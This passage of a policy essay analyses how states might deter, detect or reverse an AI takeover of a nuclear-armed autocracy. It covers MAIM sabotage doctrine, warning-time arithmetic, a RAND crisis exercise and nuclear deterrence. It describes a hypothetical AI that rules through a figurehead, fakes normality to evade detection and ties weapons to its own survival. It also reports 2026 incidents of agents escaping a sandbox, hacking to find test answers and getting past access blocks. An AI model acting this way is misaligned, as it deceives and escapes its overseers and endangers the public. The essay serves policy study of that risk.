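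This is a serious problem for indefinite containment, though State A would be easier to threaten than a rogue AI that could be spread across computers anywhere, because its server farms and power plants are at known locations. If the AI in State A needed them to pursue its goals, other states could threaten to destroy them. Software and access rules also take less time to change than submarines do, so some defences could improve quickly.

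The intervening states' computing would also help. Generous and colleagues expect research to depend less on scarce experts and more on abundant computing, and estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new code-breaking algorithms for a few hundred dollars. With nine times State A's computing, the intervening states could search much more widely for weaknesses in their own systems. They would still have to find and fix most of the dangerous ones, while the AI might need only one that they had missed. They would also rely on their own AI systems for the search, and a hidden fault in those systems could leave the same weaknesses open.

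To protect America's ability to strike back, the Los Alamos paper recommends a wide variety of weapons and constant innovation, so that no single discovery could prevent retaliation. It acknowledges that this could start a destabilising arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually limited their arms race through treaties and inspections, but the intervening states would have little reason to trust a treaty with an AI and might have to keep racing for as long as containment lasted.

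## The view that states must act before the takeover is complete

Containing an AI could mean an endless arms race, and some writers would rather prevent the takeover. While a human government still runs the country, other states can threaten it, bargain with it and damage its AI projects, perhaps with losses they could bear. Most of those options disappear once the AI runs the army. These writers mainly have in mind a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, so applying their arguments to State A is again an inference.

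### The logic of MAIM

The best-known version of this view is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that controlled it might gain weapons that overcome nuclear deterrence, and could then dominate other states. If the rival lost control, the AI would threaten every state, including the one that built it. Other states therefore have a motive to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start one.

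Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and design their own successors without human involvement. They consider it the most likely route to a sudden, overwhelming lead, and also a likely way to lose control of AI. Even the allies of a country attempting it would have good reason to be alarmed.

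The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which each side can answer an attack with a devastating one of its own. MAIM works more like the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, because the saboteur acts before the project is finished instead of retaliating after an attack. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody could prove who carried it out.

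The steps begin with espionage to learn what the rival is building, then move to covert interference with training runs, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a longer series of steps, drawn partly from his own thinking, which includes hired criminals cutting cables, assassinations of leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would wreck electronics across a continent. He thinks the later steps are far less likely than the earlier ones.

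Each step is meant partly to show that the attacker will go further, and it leaves the other government time to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja also want rivals to discuss their red lines, accept inspections and avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. They hope that mutual vulnerability will eventually support a treaty, because few governments would agree to halt development unless they could detect and stop cheating.

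MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives seven conditions for a threat of this kind to deter:

1. The target cannot do the dangerous thing without crossing the red line.
2. Other states can monitor the red line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. The target believes they are able to carry out the threat.
5. The target believes they are willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target hopes to gain.
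7. The target takes costs and benefits into account at all.

### Red lines and visibility

MIRI thinks MAIM does worst on the conditions about red lines. AI abilities improve gradually and across the board, so a model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. Even developers can't reliably predict how good a model will be, and additions after training can make it more capable. A government could therefore approach full automation in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. If other states waited until thousands of AIs were doing research unaided, they might have too little time to respond.

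Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is limited because a blackout is obvious, while a research programme can cross a vague line without anyone outside noticing.

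Jason Ross Arnold expands on this problem in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). MAIM relies heavily on watching chips, computing and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than leading American ones. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. They might also miss a powerful new design. Each side, knowing the other could make such mistakes, would be tempted to strike first.

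Inspections would help, but MIRI points out a circular problem. States would rely on the threat of sabotage to make a rival accept inspections, yet without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman also concluded from game theory that such a race would be more dangerous than the nuclear arms race. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is fair, but it shows only that MAIM might be better than an unmanaged race. States under MAIM could still misread one another badly enough to start a war.

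A red line around AI research might also fail to cover State A, which has so little of the world's AI computing that it might never attempt frontier research. It could buy or copy a foreign model, put it in charge of the army and the ministries, and lose control without any recursive self-improvement. A useful red line for this case would have to cover the handover of military and police command to AI. Most governments would call such a handover a domestic matter, and outsiders might struggle to detect it.

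### Delay and the risk of war

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training runs elsewhere. Future projects might spread their computing over many sites or put it underground. MIRI adds that developers who discover tampering can restore an earlier saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that *Refining MAIM* draws on, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed development but never halted it. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is limited.

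The threat of delay may not be much of a deterrent if the prize is world domination. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). The objection is that a government that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly what it would have lost to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid being sabotaged.

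Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a government determined to continue. That government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid the harsher steps. If it refused to talk after several rounds of sabotage, other states would learn how determined it was. Hendrycks and Khoja also stress that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The point about supply applies especially well to State A, which imports its chips.

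The government under attack could also make threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A rival might prefer the risk of domination to the risk of nuclear war. In his later review, Delaney put rough numbers on the whole argument, with the United States in the lead:

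- a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it
- a 60 percent chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage
- a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. They are personal estimates, and Delaney notes that they affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

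Threats of sabotage could also make a hostile AI more likely, judging by how a threatened ruler would behave. If he expected attacks on his data centres, he would want AI that could detect intruders, copy itself to backup sites and keep working when parts of the system failed. Those abilities would also make the AI harder for him to switch off. He would be in more of a hurry too, and have less time for safety tests. A misaligned AI that learned of the threat would have a reason to seize control early, much as Shulman expects of AIs that fear discovery or replacement. Following Hendrycks and Khoja's advice against fortifying AI projects would reduce this danger, but only if the ruler agreed to remain vulnerable.

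### Enforcing a ban on superintelligence

MIRI concludes that states should draw their red lines much earlier, around the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor both more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. Earlier red lines would delay some of AI's benefits.

The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want follows similar reasoning. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries that agree to a ban should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, he and Soares present enforcement as self-defence. They believe superintelligence would kill everyone, so they call its development "a race to suicide" and expect any government that understood this to want a ban. They argue that if the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan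 and the United Kingdom declared that they would treat any attempt to build it as a threat to their lives, even a ruler who disagreed would probably not try.

Supporters of this view want the threat to be as clear as possible, so that no one has to carry it out because of a misunderstanding. If a country went ahead anyway and responded to a limited strike by escalating, they would accept even war. Treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons offer some models for verification. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as an example of enforcement.

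A ban has two advantages over MAIM. Its enforcers would not have to guess how close a rival was to dominance, because nobody would be allowed to race. They would also accept the same limits, so a strike would look less like an attempt to win. But the ban depends on leaders sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the danger. The two grant that a reckless government might proceed if it believed it had a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

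Their precedents also fit State A badly. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when the United States struck it. Yudkowsky and Soares use North Korea to show that even rulers who break international law avoid destroying themselves, but North Korea also built its nuclear weapons in defiance of that law, and nobody stopped it by force. With 100 warheads, State A looks more like North Korea than Iran. A ban on superintelligence alone might not apply to State A, since the AI in a confined takeover is probably weaker than a superintelligence. Limits on chips and data centres would be more likely to cover it.

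### Showing restraint

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. They think such a war is particularly plausible if a country's rivals cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. The United States would make this promise out of self-interest, because a war with a country of similar strength would be extremely damaging even if it won. They note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

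A government can make the promise believable by ensuring that it would lose something by breaking it. For example, it could announce the promise publicly, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. If an aggressive government would lose c by breaking the promise and gain g from domination, it has reason to keep its word only if c is greater than g. AI might make g enormous. An aggressive government could therefore give the same assurances as a peaceful one, wait until it was strong enough, and then attack. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government that is sincere today gets new leaders, or its existing leaders become more ambitious as domination becomes achievable.

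A government could instead give a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that would make it very difficult or impossible for that government to threaten its adversaries' survival later. The more speculative ways of doing this depend on technology that does not yet exist.

Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain, and wanted to use, a decisive strategic advantage. But real governments are likely to be less certain. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would last, and then even a modest increase in trust might prevent a war. Hendrycks and Khoja had argued that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never considered whether a state could build that trust. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the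 Path to Superintelligence*, likewise proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

Restraint by the leading government addresses only part of the case for MAIM. It can persuade a rival that the government does not plan to conquer it, but no government can make promises for an AI it has lost control of. A rival that feared a takeover would want evidence that the AI was safe, and probably a way to check.

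In State A, it is mainly the intervening states that would have to offer reassurance. While the ruler still commanded his forces, they could offer to leave him in power if he put the army back under human officers. He would then face the power shift problem himself, because complying would weaken him. He would want more than a promise if he remembered that Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003 and that NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him in 2011.

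### From sabotage to reversal

Once the takeover was complete, no human in State A could accept such an offer or give in to a threat. Other states could still threaten the AI's server farms to keep it from attacking neighbouring states, but that would only contain it. Reversing the takeover would require the AI to give up control altogether. The objection that Rehman and colleagues raise against MAIM is much stronger here, since the AI could lose as much by surrendering as by being defeated. The intervening states could offer it something better than destruction, such as continued operation on computers they supervised, but neither side would have much reason to trust the other.

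Gradual escalation would also become a liability. A human government can use the pauses between steps to reconsider, but the AI could use them to copy itself, move its chips and prepare its defences. A few small cyberattacks might therefore make the AI harder to remove later.

Delay would also be worth less after a takeover. Suppose a dangerous AI project in State A needs another 24 months of work, and sabotage wipes out six months of progress every year. The project would take about four years instead of two, and governments could use the extra time to negotiate, improve safety or agree on a ban. After a takeover, the same amount of sabotage might slow the AI's growth and preserve the intervening states' lead, but the AI would rule State A in the meantime.

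Stopping a project means disabling enough of its computing to keep it from finishing, and saboteurs who fail can often try again. Reversing a completed takeover means removing every copy of the AI that could regain control, preventing it from returning, and helping people form a government. Even if force could achieve all of this, a failed attempt might provoke nuclear retaliation.

For a short period before the takeover is complete, the ruler may realise that he is losing control but still be able to give some orders. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), he is an opponent of the intervening states, but at that point he and they would want much the same thing. He might even ask them to bomb his data centres or cut off their power. Well in advance, they would need to set up a way to reach him that did not pass through the AI.

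## How much warning other states would have

Foreign governments could help a ruler who was losing control only if they found out in time. *Warning time* is the interval between the first recognisable sign of a takeover and the point after which intervention can no longer succeed. Within it, the intervening states have to notice the sign (detection), work out what lies behind it (attribution), agree on a response (decision) and carry it out (action). They succeed only if

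detection + attribution + decision + action < warning time

Nobody has measured these delays for an AI takeover. The closest evidence comes from a crisis exercise at RAND and two incidents in 2026 in which a company's AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Any conclusions about State A drawn from this evidence are inferences.

### The four delays

How quickly other states would detect a takeover depends first on how it happens. Fighting in the capital would show up on satellite images within hours, but the slow takeover that Shulman describes would produce months of small changes, each with an innocent explanation. Spies, defectors, foreign engineers and customs records would shorten the delay, which would be longer in a closed society. When the North Korean ruler Kim Jong Il died in December 2011, foreign intelligence services appear to have learned of it from state television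 two days later.

In State A, outsiders would know which country was behaving strangely but not who commanded it. A purge of generals and a burst of data-centre building could be the work of the ruler, a palace faction, foreign hackers or the AI. Outsiders could identify who was responsible faster if they could examine the AI itself, for example if a foreign developer still had a copy of the model or a defector had brought out its activity logs.

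Governments decide faster if they have agreed beforehand how they would respond to particular evidence. Decisions take longer when a mistake would have serious consequences or when the experts who understand the evidence are several levels below the leaders who must act on it.

The last delay, the time needed to carry out a response, depends on which response other states choose. After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions within four days. The American-led coalition spent longer assembling its forces and trying diplomacy, and began its air campaign 168 days after the invasion. Detection and attribution took almost no time because Iraqi tanks were in Kuwait City. If the AI in State A needed six months from the first sign to complete its automated army, a military response that took as long as the coalition's would leave about two weeks in total for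 detection, attribution and decision.

### Why an AI would keep the ruler

If an AI ruled openly, its opponents would know who controlled State A. If it ruled through the old president instead, State A could keep ordering foreign chips, and any officers and officials the AI still needed would keep obeying a leader they recognised. Foreign governments that profited from trade with State A would also have an excuse to believe him.

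Zhao Gao, the Qin courtier who called a deer a horse, had used this method earlier in his career. According to the traditional account, when the First Emperor died while touring his provinces in 210 BC, Zhao Gao and the chancellor Li Si hid the death for about two months, until the procession reached the capital. Attendants kept taking meals to the emperor's carriage, and a cartload of salted fish covered the smell of the body. Meanwhile, the two men sent the emperor's eldest son a forged order to kill himself, and he obeyed. Few people ever saw the emperor in person, so whoever controlled his documents could speak for him. An AI that already handled a ruler's messages would have much the same power.

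The figurehead could be a living man or a simulation made of generated video and a cloned voice. A living ruler could attend summits in person, but he might work out that the AI was in control and tell a foreigner who got him alone. A simulation would avoid that risk but could not appear in person. The AI would probably keep the living ruler for as long as it could and have the simulation ready for his death. Foreign governments would therefore learn more from one meeting in person, without State A's interpreters or devices, than from a year of video calls. Even a meeting would reveal little if the ruler believed he was in charge.

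### Signs visible from abroad

The most useful signs are those an ordinary dictator would have little reason to produce. The examples in the table are inferences from how an AI-run state would have to work.

| Sign | What might point to an AI | How an ordinary dictator could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Orders for chips, robots and machine tools grow while orders for uniforms, officers' housing and luxury goods fall | An automation drive, or sanctions on luxuries |
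| Power use | Data centres keep running through blackouts that reach the elite's own districts | Priority for a military project |
| Troop behaviour | Human units leave key sites and no other human guards replace them | Fear of a coup |
| Contact with known officials | People in unrelated ministries stop meeting foreigners but still answer messages promptly | A purge, an epidemic or a spy scare |

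Troop behaviour and luxury imports are probably the most informative signs, because dictators have to reward the people who keep them in power. If a regime stops rewarding its guards and survives, it may no longer need them. But a human ruler with an obedient robot army would not need guards either, so these signs are better for distinguishing an automated dictatorship from an ordinary one than for showing whether a human still commands it.

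Showing that an AI controls the state, rather than its ruler, would take evidence about whose interests the state serves. It would be suspicious if the ruler's children lost their posts, if his pet projects stopped, and if government business went on at the same pace while he was ill. Foreign governments could also ask him to switch off the AI in front of their inspectors, though the AI could shut down at one site and keep running at others.

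An AI that knew what outsiders were looking for could keep importing cognac and holding military parades so that the state seemed unchanged. Its electricity use would be harder to hide, because large server farms need power lines and give off heat that satellites can detect.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

An exercise at RAND gives some idea of how officials might handle uncertain attribution. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, but only one person in the third did.

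The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks had struck other countries. Nobody knew who was responsible, but the players had to advise the president. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

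In the first part, the players could not tell whether China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else was to blame. If China had attacked, they favoured an assertive response to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help to lock down networks. The players also wanted to know whether the attack was deliberate or accidental, whether more would follow, and which systems they could safely shut down. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive measures.

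The players identified a few steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They put most weight on preparation:

- the ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly and trace where it came from, probably with help from AI companies
- infrastructure that could survive the attack, with backup systems and secure communications
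- a detailed plan, written before the crisis, for finding compromised machines and shutting them down

They also asked for a back channel to China and for ways to counterattack, which ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

Unlike the AI in a confined takeover, the scenario's AI had spread around the world and held no state, so many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The exercise also can't show how long attribution takes, because the organisers supplied the answer in the second part. But the conflict between responses would arise in State A too. Other governments would want to reassure and bargain with the ruler if he were still in charge, but the same talks would give the AI time to build if it were in charge instead.

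### Delays in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents running on several OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment while the company was testing the models' hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test. A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

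| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | July 11–13 | June 18 |
| Victim learned of it | By July 16 | From OpenAI's email of September 10 |
| OpenAI identified its own agents | July 20, as the likely source | By August 12 |
| OpenAI told the victim | July 20 | September 10 |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | July 21 | September 24 |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. Hugging Face had not yet determined which model powered them, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and linked it to the attack the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI found out when it asked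 Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they no longer worked.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI's technical report adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation whose agents were exchanging messages, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 they found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. They repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. A day later the agents were on the internet again. Staff had seen agents breaking their limits weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand the significance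 of the message board.

The Medicare case was much slower. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent was researching public spending on medicines, met repeated blocks and found a way around them. It read non-public files and wrote files to the server. The government did not notice, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

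OpenAI told the Australian government 83 or 84 days after the intrusion, depending on the time zone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on emails tabled in parliament, shows where the delays occurred. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by August 12, at most 55 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to email an address for public tip-offs. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on September 15, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on September 19, nine days after the email.

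The first report was also incomplete. OpenAI's email said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later public statement listed credentials among what the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". That seems right, but governments that receive partial information earlier will also receive more false alarms.

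These were company systems, and neither incident was a bid for control of a state. The agents were trying to complete tasks, and the company could read its records and eventually admitted what had happened. An AI ruling State A could alter the records and would admit nothing. But intelligence services watch a nuclear-armed autocracy far more closely than anyone watched a statistics portal, and taking over an army leaves physical traces, so 84 days is not an estimate for State A. More worryingly, it was OpenAI, the agents' owner, that attributed both incidents to them. Unless a foreign developer could do the same for the AI in State A, the intervening states would have to identify its role themselves.

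### What a 29 percent chance would justify

Suppose analysts put the chance of a takeover in State A at 2 percent. Known officials then stop meeting foreigners and human troops leave the capital. The analysts judge this combination 20 times likelier if an AI has taken over than if it hasn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds before the evidence by that ratio:

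(2 / 98) × 20 = 20 / 49

Odds of 20 to 49 are a probability of 20 / 69, or 29 percent. Among 1,000 such situations, 20 would be takeovers. If the signs appeared in 80 percent of the takeovers and 4 percent of the other 980 situations, there would be 16 true alarms and about 39 false ones, so about 29 percent of the alarms would be true.

Both inputs are uncertain. No takeover has ever happened, so the 2 percent can't be based on past cases. The same evidence would raise a starting probability of 0.2 percent to only 4 percent, but would raise 10 percent to 69 percent. Further signs help most if they have separate causes. A second, independent sign with the same ratio would raise the probability from 29 percent to 89 percent. If a single purge could explain both signs, the second might be only twice as likely under a takeover as without one, and the probability would rise to just 45 percent.

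Whether to act also depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability of a takeover, s the chance that a response would work if there was one, B the harm that success would prevent, and C the harm the response would do whether or not the alarm was true. Acting is worthwhile only if

p × s × B > C

If the chance of a takeover is 29 percent, B would have to be about 17 times C to justify a freeze on advanced chip exports that has a one-in-five chance of working. That requirement is easy to meet, because a temporary freeze costs mainly lost sales and governments can lift it within days. Broader sanctions would need a stronger case, since they hurt civilians. A blockade is riskier still, because international law generally treats it as an act of war and there would be a 71 percent chance that the AI had not taken over the blockaded country.

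To justify a war with an even chance of success, B would have to be about seven times C, and C might include nuclear attacks on several cities. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that much harm to stop a superintelligence. But the AI in a confined takeover is probably weaker, and B should count only the harm that war would prevent and containment would not, so on these numbers war looks very hard to justify.

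A 29 percent chance would justify serious efforts to learn more, such as demanding a meeting with the ruler, asking to inspect data centres and moving forces to higher readiness. Waiting for the results would use up warning time. If little remained, the case for acting at once would be stronger, but a hurried attack would be less likely to succeed.

### False alarms and invented ones

With a false-alarm rate of 4 percent per country per year, governments watching 50 autocracies would get about two false alarms a year. After a decade of false alarms, they might dismiss a correct warning. Such errors are easy to make about closed regimes. In April 2020, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, disappeared from view for about three weeks, and news reports said he was gravely ill or dead before he reappeared at the opening of a fertiliser factory.

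A government might also claim, without believing it, that an AI had taken over another state. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. A country that wanted its neighbour's territory could claim that an AI controlled the neighbour's president and describe its invasion as a rescue. Rebels could say the same of their own president to win foreign help. An AI that had taken over one state might accuse another state of being under AI control, to divide the countries that opposed it.

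The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely on the claim that it had weapons of mass destruction, but searchers later found no stockpiles. A claim that an AI controlled a state would be harder to disprove. The ruler's denial would not help, because a figurehead would also deny it, and a video of him would not show who was in control. If invaders found no AI, they could say they had destroyed it along with its servers.

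Even a true warning can look conveniently timed. Albanese revealed the Medicare intrusion while at the United Nations calling for international control of AI. A journalist at the press conference asked whether the timing helped his argument, and whether a state had been behind the agent. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) shows that the question of timing also came up in Australia.

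Governments could make it harder to use a false accusation as a pretext by agreeing in advance that technical teams from several countries must separately examine the raw evidence before anyone uses force. That would lengthen the decision stage, perhaps by weeks. An accused ruler should also have some way to clear himself. He could meet foreign doctors and diplomats in person, and his human officers could show inspectors that they can switch off the army's AI, although a ruler who had automated everything might have no such officers left.

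## Whether nuclear weapons would protect an AI ruler

Even if every intervening state were certain that an AI ruled State A, they would still have to account for its 100 nuclear warheads. How well those weapons protected the AI would depend on State A's second-strike force, the weapons it could still use after a *counterforce strike*, which is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. If State A could still hit foreign cities after such a strike, invading it would be extremely dangerous. If it couldn't, the intervening states might disarm it first and invade afterwards.

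Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that a state could defeat a rival's second strike by finding and destroying every weapon, cutting the communications that carry launch orders, or shooting down the missiles in flight. They had human governments in mind on both sides, as do most writers on AI and nuclear weapons, so what follows about State A is mostly inference.

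### Who can launch

In State A the AI controls the arsenal, so it can launch without anyone's approval and nobody can refuse to carry out the order. An automated arsenal also has nobody in the position of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who correctly judged in September 1983 that a warning system's report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

In a less automated state, officers might still hold the launch keys after the AI had taken over everything else. This would be a weaker safeguard than it seems, because an AI ruling through a figurehead could send the officers a genuine order in his name or show them radar tracks of an attack that wasn't happening. Governments often promise to keep a "human in the loop", but according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, they have never agreed on what the phrase means. An article for the Modern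 War Institute at West Point adds that it is often unclear whether the promise covers the early-warning information that a launch decision might depend on.

If nuclear weapons still needed human crews to launch them, the intervening states could try to persuade those crews not to fire. Officers who learned that a machine was giving the orders might refuse to start a war for it. But they might well fire on an invader, because an invasion would look like conquest to them whoever ruled their country. Human crews therefore make an unprovoked attack by the AI less likely but do much less to make an invasion safe.

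A state with no nuclear weapons would be far easier to invade, though an AI might find substitutes. Shulman told Patel that biological weapons require less large-scale infrastructure, such as mines and centrifuges, than any other weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet bioweapons programme employed roughly 50,000 people and achieved fairly little with the biology of its day, but he expects advanced AI to do much better. The AI could threaten mass death and also prepare countermeasures, which it would offer only to those who surrendered.

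Generous and colleagues worry that AI could produce cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons that nobody can trace, which would let an attacker escape punishment. But to deter an invasion with such weapons, an AI would have to reveal that it had them and convince foreign governments that they worked. A nuclear test does that quite well, whereas a claim about a secret laboratory might look like a bluff. The AI might do better to rely on an alliance. If State A had a defence treaty with a nuclear power that believed the figurehead's denials, the ally might protect the AI without knowing it.

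### Perimeter and other automatic systems

A government can also arrange for retaliation after it has been destroyed. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand.

Its existence is well established. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984, in what turned out to be a test of the system. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from a book on AI, dates the system's deployment to within two years of Petrov's false alarm. Sergey Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that it existed.

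It is less clear how much of the system was automatic. Blair wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if an attack killed or neutralised the top commanders. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped build it, described a more limited system. According to his account, as reported in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, officials first had to switch it on in a crisis. It then monitored for nuclear explosions with seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. If it detected any, it tried to contact the political and military leaders, and it treated their silence as a sign that it was time to retaliate. Yarynich said people were still involved, and later accounts usually say that a few duty officers in a deep bunker would make the final decision. His version probably deserves more weight because he worked on the system, but outsiders cannot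 check it.

Its purpose is also open to interpretation. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which Yarynich and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, say the system was meant to restrain Moscow. A leader who knew retaliation was certain would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. Russia reportedly still keeps the system in service, but there is little reliable public information about how much Russia has changed it.

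North Korea made a similar threat in 2022, declaring that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". This may mean that a machine would launch the strike, or only that human officers have standing orders to do so.

An AI ruler could leave a copy of itself at every launch site, so it would need no special machinery to retaliate after an attack. It might also tie the weapons to its own survival. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect that some frightened states might build systems that launch unless someone sends a coded cancellation at regular intervals. If the AI in State A sent these codes, nearly any method of removing it, including cutting its power, wiping its servers or bombing its data centres, could set off the missiles.

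The arrangement would be dangerous for the AI too, because a software fault or a long power cut could start a war it didn't want. The threat would also deter nobody unless the AI announced it, and foreign intelligence services would then try to find out whether it was true.

### The AI's threat to foreign cities

Nuclear weapons have let weak states resist much stronger ones. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, yet can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. In an interview with Rodriguez, he explained the usual theory that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear states depends less on which side is stronger than on which cares more about the issue and will run a greater risk of escalation.

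An AI ruler might do very well in a contest of nuclear threats. When a human leader threatens to use nuclear weapons, his opponents can reasonably doubt that he would sacrifice his own people, his family and himself. An AI that placed no value on State A's population would be easier to believe. It would also have no public to calm and no generals urging it to back down.

An AI ruler's nuclear threat would be much more believable against an invasion that was about to succeed than against an export ban. If the AI destroyed a foreign city over an export ban, it would invite an attack on everything it controlled and give up a tolerable position for very little. If an invasion was about to succeed, the AI would have nothing left to protect by holding back. Containment therefore gives both sides a reason for restraint, but an attempt at reversal takes away the AI's reason, and the danger of a nuclear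 strike is greatest when the invaders are closest to winning.

### Could outsiders deter the AI?

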